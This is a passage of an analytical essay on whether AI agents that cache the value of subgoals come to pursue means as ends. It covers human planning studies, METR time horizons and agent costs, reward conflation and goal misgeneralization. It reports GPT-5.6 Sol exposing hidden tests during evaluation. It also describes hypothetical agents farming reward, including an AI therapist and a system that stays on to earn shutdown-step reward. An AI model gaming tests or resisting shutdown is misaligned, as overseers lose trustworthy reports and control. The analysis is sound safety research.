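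Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 700 milliseconds. In both groups, the best fit to people's choices was a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step and then using stored value, with no pure habit at the first choice. The hurried group relied less on planning both steps, both after winning (p = 0.011) and after not winning (p = 0.027), and more on planning one step and then using stored value (p < 0.01). At the second choice, where only one step remained, stored value had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the slower group.

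The result supports the idea that agents store the worth of intermediate states in order to plan less. But both groups were small and consisted of London students in their twenties, and the search they cut short had only four possible pairs of choices and sixteen outcomes, counting the chance moves. Exponential growth can't explain why anyone would avoid such a small search. The students were limited by time and attention, which can run out long before a search gets large.

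*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) presents a planning model that extends a branch only while the expected improvement in the decision is worth the delay. In simulations, the model plans less deeply under time pressure and shifts from planning toward habit with practice, as people and animals do.

People also cut branches for worse reasons. Quentin Huys and co-authors (2012) had participants plan sequences of moves through six states, where each move won or lost money. When a branch began with a large loss, people tended to stop considering it, even if it contained the best sequence. For example, losing 70 and then gaining 140 is better than gaining 20 twice, but a person who stops at the loss won't discover this. Unlike the alpha-beta pruning of chess programs, this kind of pruning can discard the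 best option. It looks more like a reflex, and it saves work but causes predictable errors, as does a stored worth that is wrong in some contexts.

### Storing sequences instead of worth

Some apparent evidence for stored value may come from macro-actions. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed the reverse of Cushman and Morris's arrangement. In their account, people choose by planning, but they may choose a ready-made sequence of actions. If a person who has just won with "left, then right" runs the whole sequence again, the first choice repeats even without a stored value for "left". The second choice can reveal this, because it should follow automatically from the first even when a rare transition has put the person in the wrong room.

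Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to distinguish learning stored values for actions from planning with ready-made action sequences, which the ordinary two-step task confounds. They found evidence that people do both.

### Bringing stored values up to date

If people store worth, it matters how quickly they correct it. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) first taught participants that action A was better than action B. Later, without choosing between A and B again, participants learned that A led to a worse place than B did. An agent that corrects values only along the paths it travels would still prefer A, but many participants switched to preferring B.

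Participants seem to have made their corrections between decisions. A distracting task during the second lesson weakened the change, but the same distraction during the final choice made no difference. A short rest before the final choice strengthened the change. These results fit an algorithm called Dyna, which replays imagined experience from a world model between decisions and trains its stored values on it. If people do something similar, their stored values can stay quick to use and still track changes in the world. A network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot update its stored values between tasks in this way.

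People only partly update their preferences when rewards or paths change. Ida Momennejad and co-authors (2017) taught people that one starting point led through a middle state to a large reward, and that another led through a different middle state to a small one. Then, starting from the middle states, some people learned that the two rewards had swapped, and others learned that the paths to the rewards had swapped. Both changes should reverse the preference between the starting points, but people adjusted better to the change in rewards than to the change in paths.

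An agent that recomputed everything would adjust equally well to changed rewards and changed paths, while one that relied only on a stored worth for each starting point would adjust to neither. People behave more like an agent that stores where each state leads, as successor features do, and looks up the current reward there. Because people adjusted somewhat to the changed paths, they must have combined this storage with some planning.

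### Which subgoals people choose

A computational account can predict how people divide up tasks. In another study with the six-state task, Huys et al. (2015) found that participants broke long sequences into shorter ones at points that saved nearly as much computation as possible. They then reused favourite sequences for the pieces, and these favourites differed from person to person.

Correa and colleagues' model weighs the quality of plans against the effort of planning, which it measures as the amount of search averaged over the trips a person might have to make. They analysed 11,117 small maps of connected places and then tested 806 people on 30 maps drawn at random. People's choices agreed better with this model than with two rival theories, but they agreed best with a simple rule that the model justifies, which is to pick the place that lies on the most shortest routes. For example,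 a building might have two wings of four rooms each, with every room opening onto the other rooms in its wing and onto a shared lobby. The lobby lies on the shortest route between 16 of the 28 pairs of rooms, and no room lies on the shortest route between any other two. The lobby is a good subgoal for the same reason that a motorway junction is a good transit node, and the model selects it without storing its worth.

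Choosing subgoals also takes computation. Felix Binder and co-authors (2021) simulated a builder that had to fill a given outline with blocks. One version planned all its subgoals, each a region of the outline, before placing anything. Another chose a region, filled it and only then chose the next. The second succeeded about as often with a fraction of the computation, and both did better than a version with no subgoals. With four candidate regions at each of six stages, planning everything ahead means comparing 4,096 combinations, while choosing two regions at a time means comparing 16 combinations three times. As with the hierarchical planners, this reduction depends on early choices not spoiling later ones. The simulations show that people could use this strategy with limited computation, but don't establish that they do.

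A good subgoal sometimes lies off the shortest route. *A space of goals* cites the mountaineers' technique of "aiming off". A hiker in fog who heads straight for a bridge may reach the river and not know whether the bridge is to the left or the right. If she heads well to the left of the bridge instead, she knows to turn right at the river. This path is longer but takes less information to follow.

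### Planning with a simplified picture

People also simplify the problem they are planning for. Mark Ho and co-authors (2022) had participants find their way around obstacles on a grid, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants had paid most attention to the obstacles that affected their choice of route and could hardly recall some of the others. Ho and co-authors explain this with a model in which a person plans on a simplified version of the grid that leaves out whatever makes little difference to the plan.

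This is the state abstraction that the reply to the argument relies on, built on the spot for one goal. A traveller with a different destination would notice different obstacles. As with the coarser abstractions, finding the best simplification takes more planning than it saves, because the model compares how well plans made in different simplifications would turn out. People must find a good enough simplification with less planning, perhaps by noticing what lies near the straight line to the goal.

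### From small tasks to longer ones

Bas van Opheusden and co-authors (2023) studied planning with a board game because a task with two or three choices can't show how deeply people can plan. Two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The researchers fitted a model to players' moves that searches ahead and evaluates positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a free fourth square. The model also predicted how long players thought and where they looked. Stronger players searched deeper, both in laboratory sessions and in a large set of games from a phone app, and they remembered positions more accurately.

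Practice thus made people plan more, whereas it made the rats plan less when pressing levers. This may be because a lever always presents the same problem, so a stored answer is enough, while a game soon reaches positions the player has never seen. The player can still reuse a way of judging positions, which improves search but doesn't replace it. Chess programs also became strong by combining search with a way of judging positions.

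But even this game lasts minutes, and the other experiments took an hour or a few days. None of them followed someone through a project of several months, where a subgoal such as saving money may keep its stored worth for years after the reason for it has gone. People also have different limits from trained networks. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, while a network can follow many routes in parallel, as the Sokoban network does. Some of the results may still apply to networks. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks trained to travel between points on a map developed subgoal preferences like those of people. If so, these preferences come at least partly from the shape of the task and do not require a human memory.

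## The cost of longer tasks for deployed AI agents

Companies now give AI agents software work that would take a person several hours. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, and reads the result before choosing its next action. The length and cost of the tasks these agents complete are relevant to step 3 of the argument, the claim that computing power does not keep up with the cost of planning.

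### How long a task an agent can finish

The nonprofit METR measures this with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. Length means the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its more than one hundred software tasks and averages their successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

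METR leaves out work that splits easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Later parts of a long task therefore depend on earlier ones, which makes the horizon a reasonable measure of planning.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. According to the same essay, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives one doubling every four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16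 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a new set of measurements that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

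The horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the horizons for 80 per cent success are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in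 difficulty.

METR's tasks are also all self-contained, whereas most projects lasting months require collaboration (METR, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons there. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

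### What an hour of work costs

Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether longer horizons came simply from spending more. He measured an agent's hourly cost, the cost of a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. METR's total spending can't show this, because METR keeps running an agent until its performance stops improving, and sometimes for much longer.

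Ord worked instead from a METR chart that plots the horizon each agent reaches against the money it spends on a task. Both scales are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each agent, Ord drew the cheapest line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon below this point and less than doubles it above.

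Hourly costs at the agents' sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near each agent's limit. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much in total.

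Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where 10 per cent more spending adds only 1 per cent to the horizon. At that rate, doubling the horizon would require about a thousand times the spending. Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would make each new horizon impractically expensive when an agent first reaches it.

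Ord also listed weaknesses in the data. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of the earlier o1, and the true costs could be several times lower. Some models did not submit their answers until the last moment, so their curves looked flat while they were still making progress. The chart covered few models, and he did not fit a trend or plot cost against release date.

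Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. The price of a capability falls quickly once some model has it. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of text) to reach 27 per cent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold per year, but says that the trend may slow and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

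If prices fall that fast, o3's $350 an hour would drop to the human rate of $120 in about six to eight months. Ord's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible, because the best agents can become more expensive per hour while tasks of the length that last year's best agents could handle become cheaper. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for those steps each time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users.

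More recent figures come mostly from the companies themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut the price per token by only 20 per cent, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

Spending can rise even as prices fall. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Running more agents also raises the total, so the increase doesn't show that a given task became more expensive.

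### Retries and checks

An agent that fails can try again, and the cost of doing so depends on when failures happen. Ord had earlier proposed a constant failure rate, in which an agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

An agent has a 1 in 32 chance of completing a task five times as long as its horizon. If it finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded, and starts again after each failure, it needs 32 attempts on average. Each is five horizons long, so the total is 160 horizons of work. If it noticed each failure immediately but still had to start from the beginning, it would need about 45 horizons.

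If the agent checks its work after each fifth of the task and saves what passes, it only has to repeat the stage that failed. Each stage is one horizon long and succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes 10 horizons of work instead of 160. For a task $n$ horizons long, checking after every horizon reduces the average work from $n2^n$ to $2n$. Checking also takes work, which limits how many stages are worth having. If each check takes a fifth of a horizon, the total is 12 horizons with five stages, about 10 with ten and nearly 11 with twenty.

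The agent needs subgoals for this, and a test of whether it has reached each one, but no stored worth.

The saving depends on good checks. A program's first module might pass every test even if its design makes the fourth module impossible, and retrying the fourth would not fix that. An agent may also cheat on the checks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score it. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Some work has no reliable automatic check. In one task from the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

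Retries also help less if the agent keeps failing at the same thing. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a task has five stages, each with a one-in-three chance of being one the agent always fails, only $(2/3)^5$, or about 13 per cent, of such tasks have no stage of that kind. On the other 87 per cent, checks would show where the agent is stuck, but it would need a different route or human help to finish.

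Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the agent progresses. Hamilton's curve, the Weibull distribution, can take the form

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with a lower $k$ it declines as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent with $k = 0.6$ would complete the five-horizon task about 16 per cent of the time, so retrying the whole task until it succeeded would take about 31 horizons of work on average. Checking the work at five stages, with each stage a fresh start, would reduce that to 10 horizons. This is a threefold reduction, compared with sixteenfold when $k = 1$.

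The data are not enough to tell which curve is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Hamilton's implies a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. The measured failure rate would also decline with length if an agent always solved some tasks and always failed others, even if no run became safer as it went on. In that case, the estimate of 31 horizons would be too optimistic, because retries would keep failing on the same tasks.

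OpenAI's internal figures also show agents' success rate falling slowly as tasks get longer. In October 2026, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would have reduced the success rate from 46 per cent to about 21. But OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that this choice may have changed as the models improved.

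### What the cost curves reveal

Agents' task horizons have grown too fast for agents to be searching exhaustively, which by the earlier calculation would lengthen their plans by only about one step every 17 months. Anthropic's agents went from five-hour to 12-hour tasks in less than three months. If an hour of human work corresponds to 50 agent actions, that adds 350 actions, and with only two options for each, an exhaustive search would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{105}$.

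By Ord's figures, models became about 4,000 times larger over seven years and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If computation is proportional to both, a rough estimate is that computation per task grew 400-million-fold. This is an upper estimate, because many large models use only part of their weights for each token. Over the same period, horizons went from a few seconds to a few hours. If that means three seconds to three hours, computation per task grew with roughly the 2.4th power of the horizon.

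This growth is much slower than the exponential growth of step 1, but it still multiplies the computation per task by about 17 each year. Agents could sustain it because the earliest tasks took almost no computation. It cannot continue for long unless hardware or algorithms improve as fast, so step 3 has some support even though agents do not do all the computation a full search would require.

The curves do not show how agents avoid that cost. An agent would have a longer horizon if it made fewer mistakes because it had a better world model, repeated less work because it divided the task and tested each part, or spent less time on bad intermediate states because it had stored their worth. Epoch AI mentions another possibility, distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. This is a form of amortization, but the small model may learn only which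 steps to take and not what each is worth. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove one component at a time while keeping the budget fixed, as Park and colleagues did when they removed the ratings of subgoals.

### Plans of a thousand steps

Formal planning problems allow a stricter test of length, because a program can verify every step of a plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which moved passengers by elevator in 1,729 steps.

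The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with the best of three classical planners in each domain, out of 45 problems. The second column gives the longest plan LAMA found, which may be longer than necessary.

| Domain | Longest plan found by LAMA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 21 | 45 | 38 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 62 | 25 | 21 |
| Transport | 212 | 30 | 33 |
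| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 252 | 44 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 860 | 15 | 22 |
| Blocks world | 1,194 | 34 | 29 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 1,194 | 16 | 34 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 1,438 | 36 | 45 |

Plan length alone does not explain these results. The longest plans in the blocks world and Rovers were equally long, but Gemini solved more than twice as many problems in the blocks world. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. An agent that knows the pattern can write a long plan with little search.

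To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on these versions, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Its written reasoning often identified four of the domains, including Sokoban and the blocks world, from their structure alone, so some of its success may come from similar problems in its training data. It never identified the other four, but its scores on them fell by only one to four problems each.

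The language models need clusters of graphics processors and orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve a problem within seconds. For these problems, searching with a heuristic computed from scratch still takes far less computation than running a large trained network. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

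Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often handles long plans in the blocks world by putting every block on the table before building the stacks. Bylander noted this method, which needs no stored values.

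## From stored worth to valuing a means for itself

The argument's last step is that a stored worth can turn into a terminal goal. The robot can also fetch a useless key out of habit or because a stored number is out of date, so this step needs a criterion. The criterion is that an agent values a means for itself if it keeps pursuing the means while knowing that the means no longer serves the goal.

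To know this, the robot must have noticed that the door is open and concluded that the key is useless for this delivery. It could see the open door and still go to the mail room if it read the number six under "key" and never connected that number with the door. With enough time to plan the whole delivery, it would walk straight to the laboratory. A robot that wanted keys for themselves would still go for one, and would look for another way to get it if the mail room were closed. People who choose goals partly from habit, as in Cushman and Morris's experiments, do not clearly meet the criterion, since they may have thought the goal would still be rewarded.

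### When learning corrects a stored worth

Suppose the robot keeps learning by moving the key's stored worth a tenth of the way toward what it has just observed after each delivery. On the first delivery through an open door, the key saves nothing, so its stored worth falls from 6 to 5.4. After 7 such deliveries the stored worth is below 3, and after 18 it is below 1. AlphaGo Zero's early tendency to capture stones greedily faded in a similar way, because it kept learning from further games what captures were worth.

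If the robot's weights are fixed, the number stays at six however many open doors it passes. Rare feedback has nearly the same effect. If the door is open on one delivery in a hundred, the number settles at about 5.94, and the robot still takes the long way whenever the door is open. Training does little to change this, because the robot wastes only six steps per hundred deliveries.

According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an agent may keep behaving as before even after its reward drops to zero, depending on how it learns. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, each change to the network is proportional to the reward that follows an action, so a reward of zero changes nothing. By contrast, an agent that learns values would lower its estimates each time it did not receive the reward it expected. Persistence after the reward ends can therefore result from the learning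 rule, and is weak evidence of what the agent wants.

A stored worth that is never corrected isn't a terminal goal either. A robot with fixed weights can't correct the number by changing its weights, but it can still override it by planning the delivery afresh when it decides.

### Proxies computed in advance

Hubinger and colleagues, who compared search with ready-made rules in a toy model, also asked what objective a learned searcher would have. Training selects a system by its behaviour, so the system's own objective only has to produce good behaviour on the training tasks. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards the lamp being on, a system whose objective is to have the lamp on behaves identically to one whose objective is to press the button.

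One reason training might favour the button is what they call "proxy choice as pre-computation". A searcher that cares only about the final goal has to work out, whenever it acts, which features of its surroundings matter to that goal. This takes computation and can go wrong. Training can do this computation once, by making the useful features part of the objective, which leaves the searcher more computation for finding better plans. Their main illustration is evolution, which gave people desires for food, mates and company. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

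The proxy needs a fairly stable causal link to the goal, but not a perfect one. Suppose wanting the key saves the robot two steps' worth of thinking time on every delivery but makes it take six extra steps when the door is open. The proxy then saves time overall as long as the door is open on fewer than one delivery in three.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure toward proxies to grow as the environment becomes more complex, because the searcher then has more to work out and more features could serve as proxies. Penalizing running time makes a learned searcher less likely to develop, because search is slow. But if one develops anyway, the penalty favours a searcher that pursues proxies, even if it does somewhat worse on the task than one with the intended goal.

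A reader of the paper objected that penalizing program length should have a different effect. In a varied environment an agent needs different proxies for different situations, along with rules for trading them off, and listing them all can take more space than stating the one goal they serve. Some human desires, such as the wish for status, are complicated. The reader expected that with enough varied training data, a preference for short programs would eventually lead to the intended goal, while a preference for fast ones would lead to something like a look-up table. The reply broadly accepted this contrast but added that the simplest objective that fits a finite set of training tasks will rarely be exactly the intended one.

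The pre-computation argument explains stored worth better than it explains terminal goals. The robot saves the same computation whether it treats the six as an estimate or pursues the key as an end. If it pursues the key as an end, it also no longer has to represent the delivery and its connection with the key, but then it can't notice when that connection breaks. That representation improves the robot's performance in training only if training includes open doors. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a system may first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, come to pursue the intended goal, because pursuing that goal takes additional machinery to relate the proxies to it.

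Another reader proposed computing the intended objective while the agent runs and stopping the agent when its score falls. This could catch a robot that wastes steps on keys. Someone replied that a low score doesn't help if it comes after a catastrophic action.

### A reward that pays for the means

A means can also become an end before the agent learns anything, because the reward function already rewards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a little of this can ruin an agent's behaviour. Its example has three states, which could represent the delivery robot waiting for an order, holding the key and having delivered the parcel. Waiting earns 0, holding the key earns −1 and a delivery earns a large reward $M$. In each state the robot chooses to move or to stay. Moving from waiting to holding the key succeeds only with a small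 probability $\epsilon$. Moving from the key state leads to the delivery, and after a delivery the robot always returns to waiting. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1/98. A full round then takes, on average, 98 steps of waiting, plus one step with the key and one for the delivery. The robot earns 99 over these 100 steps, or 0.99 a step. A robot that picks up the key and holds it forever earns −1 a step, which is the worst possible average.

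Now suppose the robot trains on a proxy reward that is correct except that it gives $M/20$, or 5, for holding the key. A full round yields 105 over 100 steps, or 1.05 a step, while standing still with the key yields 5 a step, so a robot that maximizes this reward never delivers a parcel.

Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how far the proxy reward $\hat r$ has moved from the true reward $r$ toward the value $V$ of each state, ignoring changes of scale and the addition of a constant:

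$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V.$$

$\beta$ is the degree of conflation. With the figures above, the state with the key is worth about 97 more than waiting, because the delivery is one step away. A $\beta$ of just over 0.02 is enough to make standing still the best policy. They prove that in this example any fixed $\beta > 0$ leads to an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

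Such errors can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two recordings of the robot may prefer the one that ends with the robot holding the key, because a delivery is likely to follow. A common learning method assumes that people judge only the reward earned within each recording, so it credits the key itself. Marklund and colleagues model people as adding the value of the final state to the reward along the way. If people who judge this way compare single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the common method learns the value function as the reward, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with $\epsilon$ = 1/98, the robot then stays with the key for any $M$ above about 1.01.

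Borja Ibarz and co-authors saw something similar in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which MuZero scored zero, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. The agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely, because the learned reward was high for climbing the ladder and finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

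Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist gets learned reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. In another hypothetical case, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system gets learned reward for steps toward shutdown. The system then has an incentive to stay on and keep taking such steps.

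The harm depends on the agent being unable to return often to states with high reward, but able to stay in, or often return to, states that are valuable only for what they lead to. If an order arrived every eight steps on average, a round would take ten steps and earn 10.5 a step under the same flawed reward, so the robot would keep delivering parcels. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for rewards learned in practice.

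Rewarding a means doesn't have to make an agent value it for itself. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gains reward when it reaches a better state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so it gains nothing extra by standing still.

Under the flawed reward, the robot can know that the key will never open another door and still hold on to it. The robot meets the criterion if the goal in question is the person's. But this example does not depend on steps 1 to 4 of the argument, because it does not require long plans, computationally demanding search or a stored worth inside the agent. A robot with a perfect world model and unlimited computing power would also stay with the key, and better planning would only help it find that policy sooner.

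### Robots and language models that collect useless keys

The keys-and-chests experiment, based on a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, is the classic demonstration of step 5. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce, and it then collected useless keys in mazes where they were plentiful. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already has, and Langosco and colleagues report that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. It seems to have learned to approach anything that looked like a key, which makes it harder to say that it valued keys. The experiment does not show whether the agent had registered that the keys outnumbered the chests, let alone concluded that the extra ones were useless.

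The maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps explain why training permits an agent to value a means for itself. Where chests far outnumber keys, a mouse that wants keys as well as chests collects keys somewhat earlier than it should, but still goes on to open chests. Training can therefore correct the mouse only through the few steps it wastes.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a similar problem to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a small maze and an explanation of what keys and doors do, and it reasoned in words before choosing each move. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

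The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical maze without the key.

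This is better evidence than the keys-and-chests result, because the model had enough information to see that the key was useless. However, pursuing the key rarely kept it from reaching the goal, and in the maze with two routes, picking up the key did not require a detour. The model may have learned from its training text that keys in mazes usually matter. To meet the criterion, it would have to conclude in its reasoning that the key was useless and then go out of its way to get it.

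### What should happen as agents plan better

Researchers disagree about whether better planning makes a stored worth less likely to become an end. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that agents pursue means differently from ends. They imagine a person who has run out of cocoa and whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but does care if the eggs break on the way to buy cocoa, because the cake still needs them. Fetching cocoa as a means therefore comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the rest of the plan.

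In a restaurant, the constraints are broader because nobody knows what customers will order next. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake also has to leave clean plates and put the eggs where the other chefs will find them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI system whose goals are all of this kind, with no terminal goal. Such a system would avoid interfering with most other plans and keep its own behaviour easy to check.

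Commenters objected that the chefs cooperate because they work for the same restaurant, and that a kitchen's rules do little for its cockroaches. Another commenter expected strict constraints to be either easy to get around or so tight that the agent could hardly act. A stored worth also leaves the constraints out. If the robot stores only the number six under "key", it has no record that it should leave the mail room's key cabinet in working order. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, turning a means into an end would change how carefully the agent pursues it as well as how long.

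In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, described how a very capable planner might use stored worth without being misled by it. He imagined an AI system that controls many robots but can't plan all their movements together. It could give everything it uses an internal price, make each decision separately by seeking a local profit, and then revise the prices.

For example, suppose a fleet of robots has ten working hours a day. Delivering a parcel is worth 30 and takes two hours, and cleaning a room is worth 10 and takes one. With three parcels waiting, the best plan is to deliver all three and clean four rooms. One more hour would let the fleet clean one more room, so an hour is worth 10. A robot that knows this can choose its tasks without considering the whole plan. A parcel is worth 30 and uses hours worth 20, so the robot should deliver it, while a room is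 worth exactly as much as the hour it takes. With six parcels waiting, the fleet spends all ten hours delivering five of them. An hour is then worth 15, so cleaning is no longer worthwhile. If there is nothing to do, an hour is worth nothing.

A commenter explained that economic theory guarantees such prices under certain assumptions, such as that one agent's demand for a good doesn't depend on who else has it. Another noted that some effects, such as damage to the planner's reputation, may take more computation to price than to avoid. Byrnes also assumed that the planner notices anything it has left unpriced. His proposal agrees with step 4, because a planner with limited computation stores the worth of its means. But it doesn't support step 5 as long as the planner keeps revising the prices, which it can't do if they are stored in fixed weights.

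Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope helped develop, gives more support to step 5. It holds that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that an agent does not necessarily aim at reward itself. Shards are groups of computations that led toward reward in the past and become active again in similar situations, whether or not they are still useful. If reward has repeatedly followed fetching the key, the tendency to fetch it becomes one of the influences on the robot's choices, and so part of what the robot values. When several shards are active, they compete or combine to determine what the agent does.

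On this view, greater ability doesn't necessarily remove old subgoals. An agent that can foresee how future rewards would change it may avoid them to keep its present values. For example, most people know that heroin is intensely pleasurable and avoid it partly because it would change what they care about.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* accepts that reinforcement strengthens such computations, but says it is hard to derive falsifiable predictions from this. If an agent happens to make a useless move just before a reward, training strengthens that move too, but the definition of a shard excludes it. The essay also suggests that early heuristics may not persist. Once an agent plans competently toward a few outcomes closely tied to reward, it may unlearn those heuristics because they no longer help. Small errors in the few remaining goals could then have very large effects.

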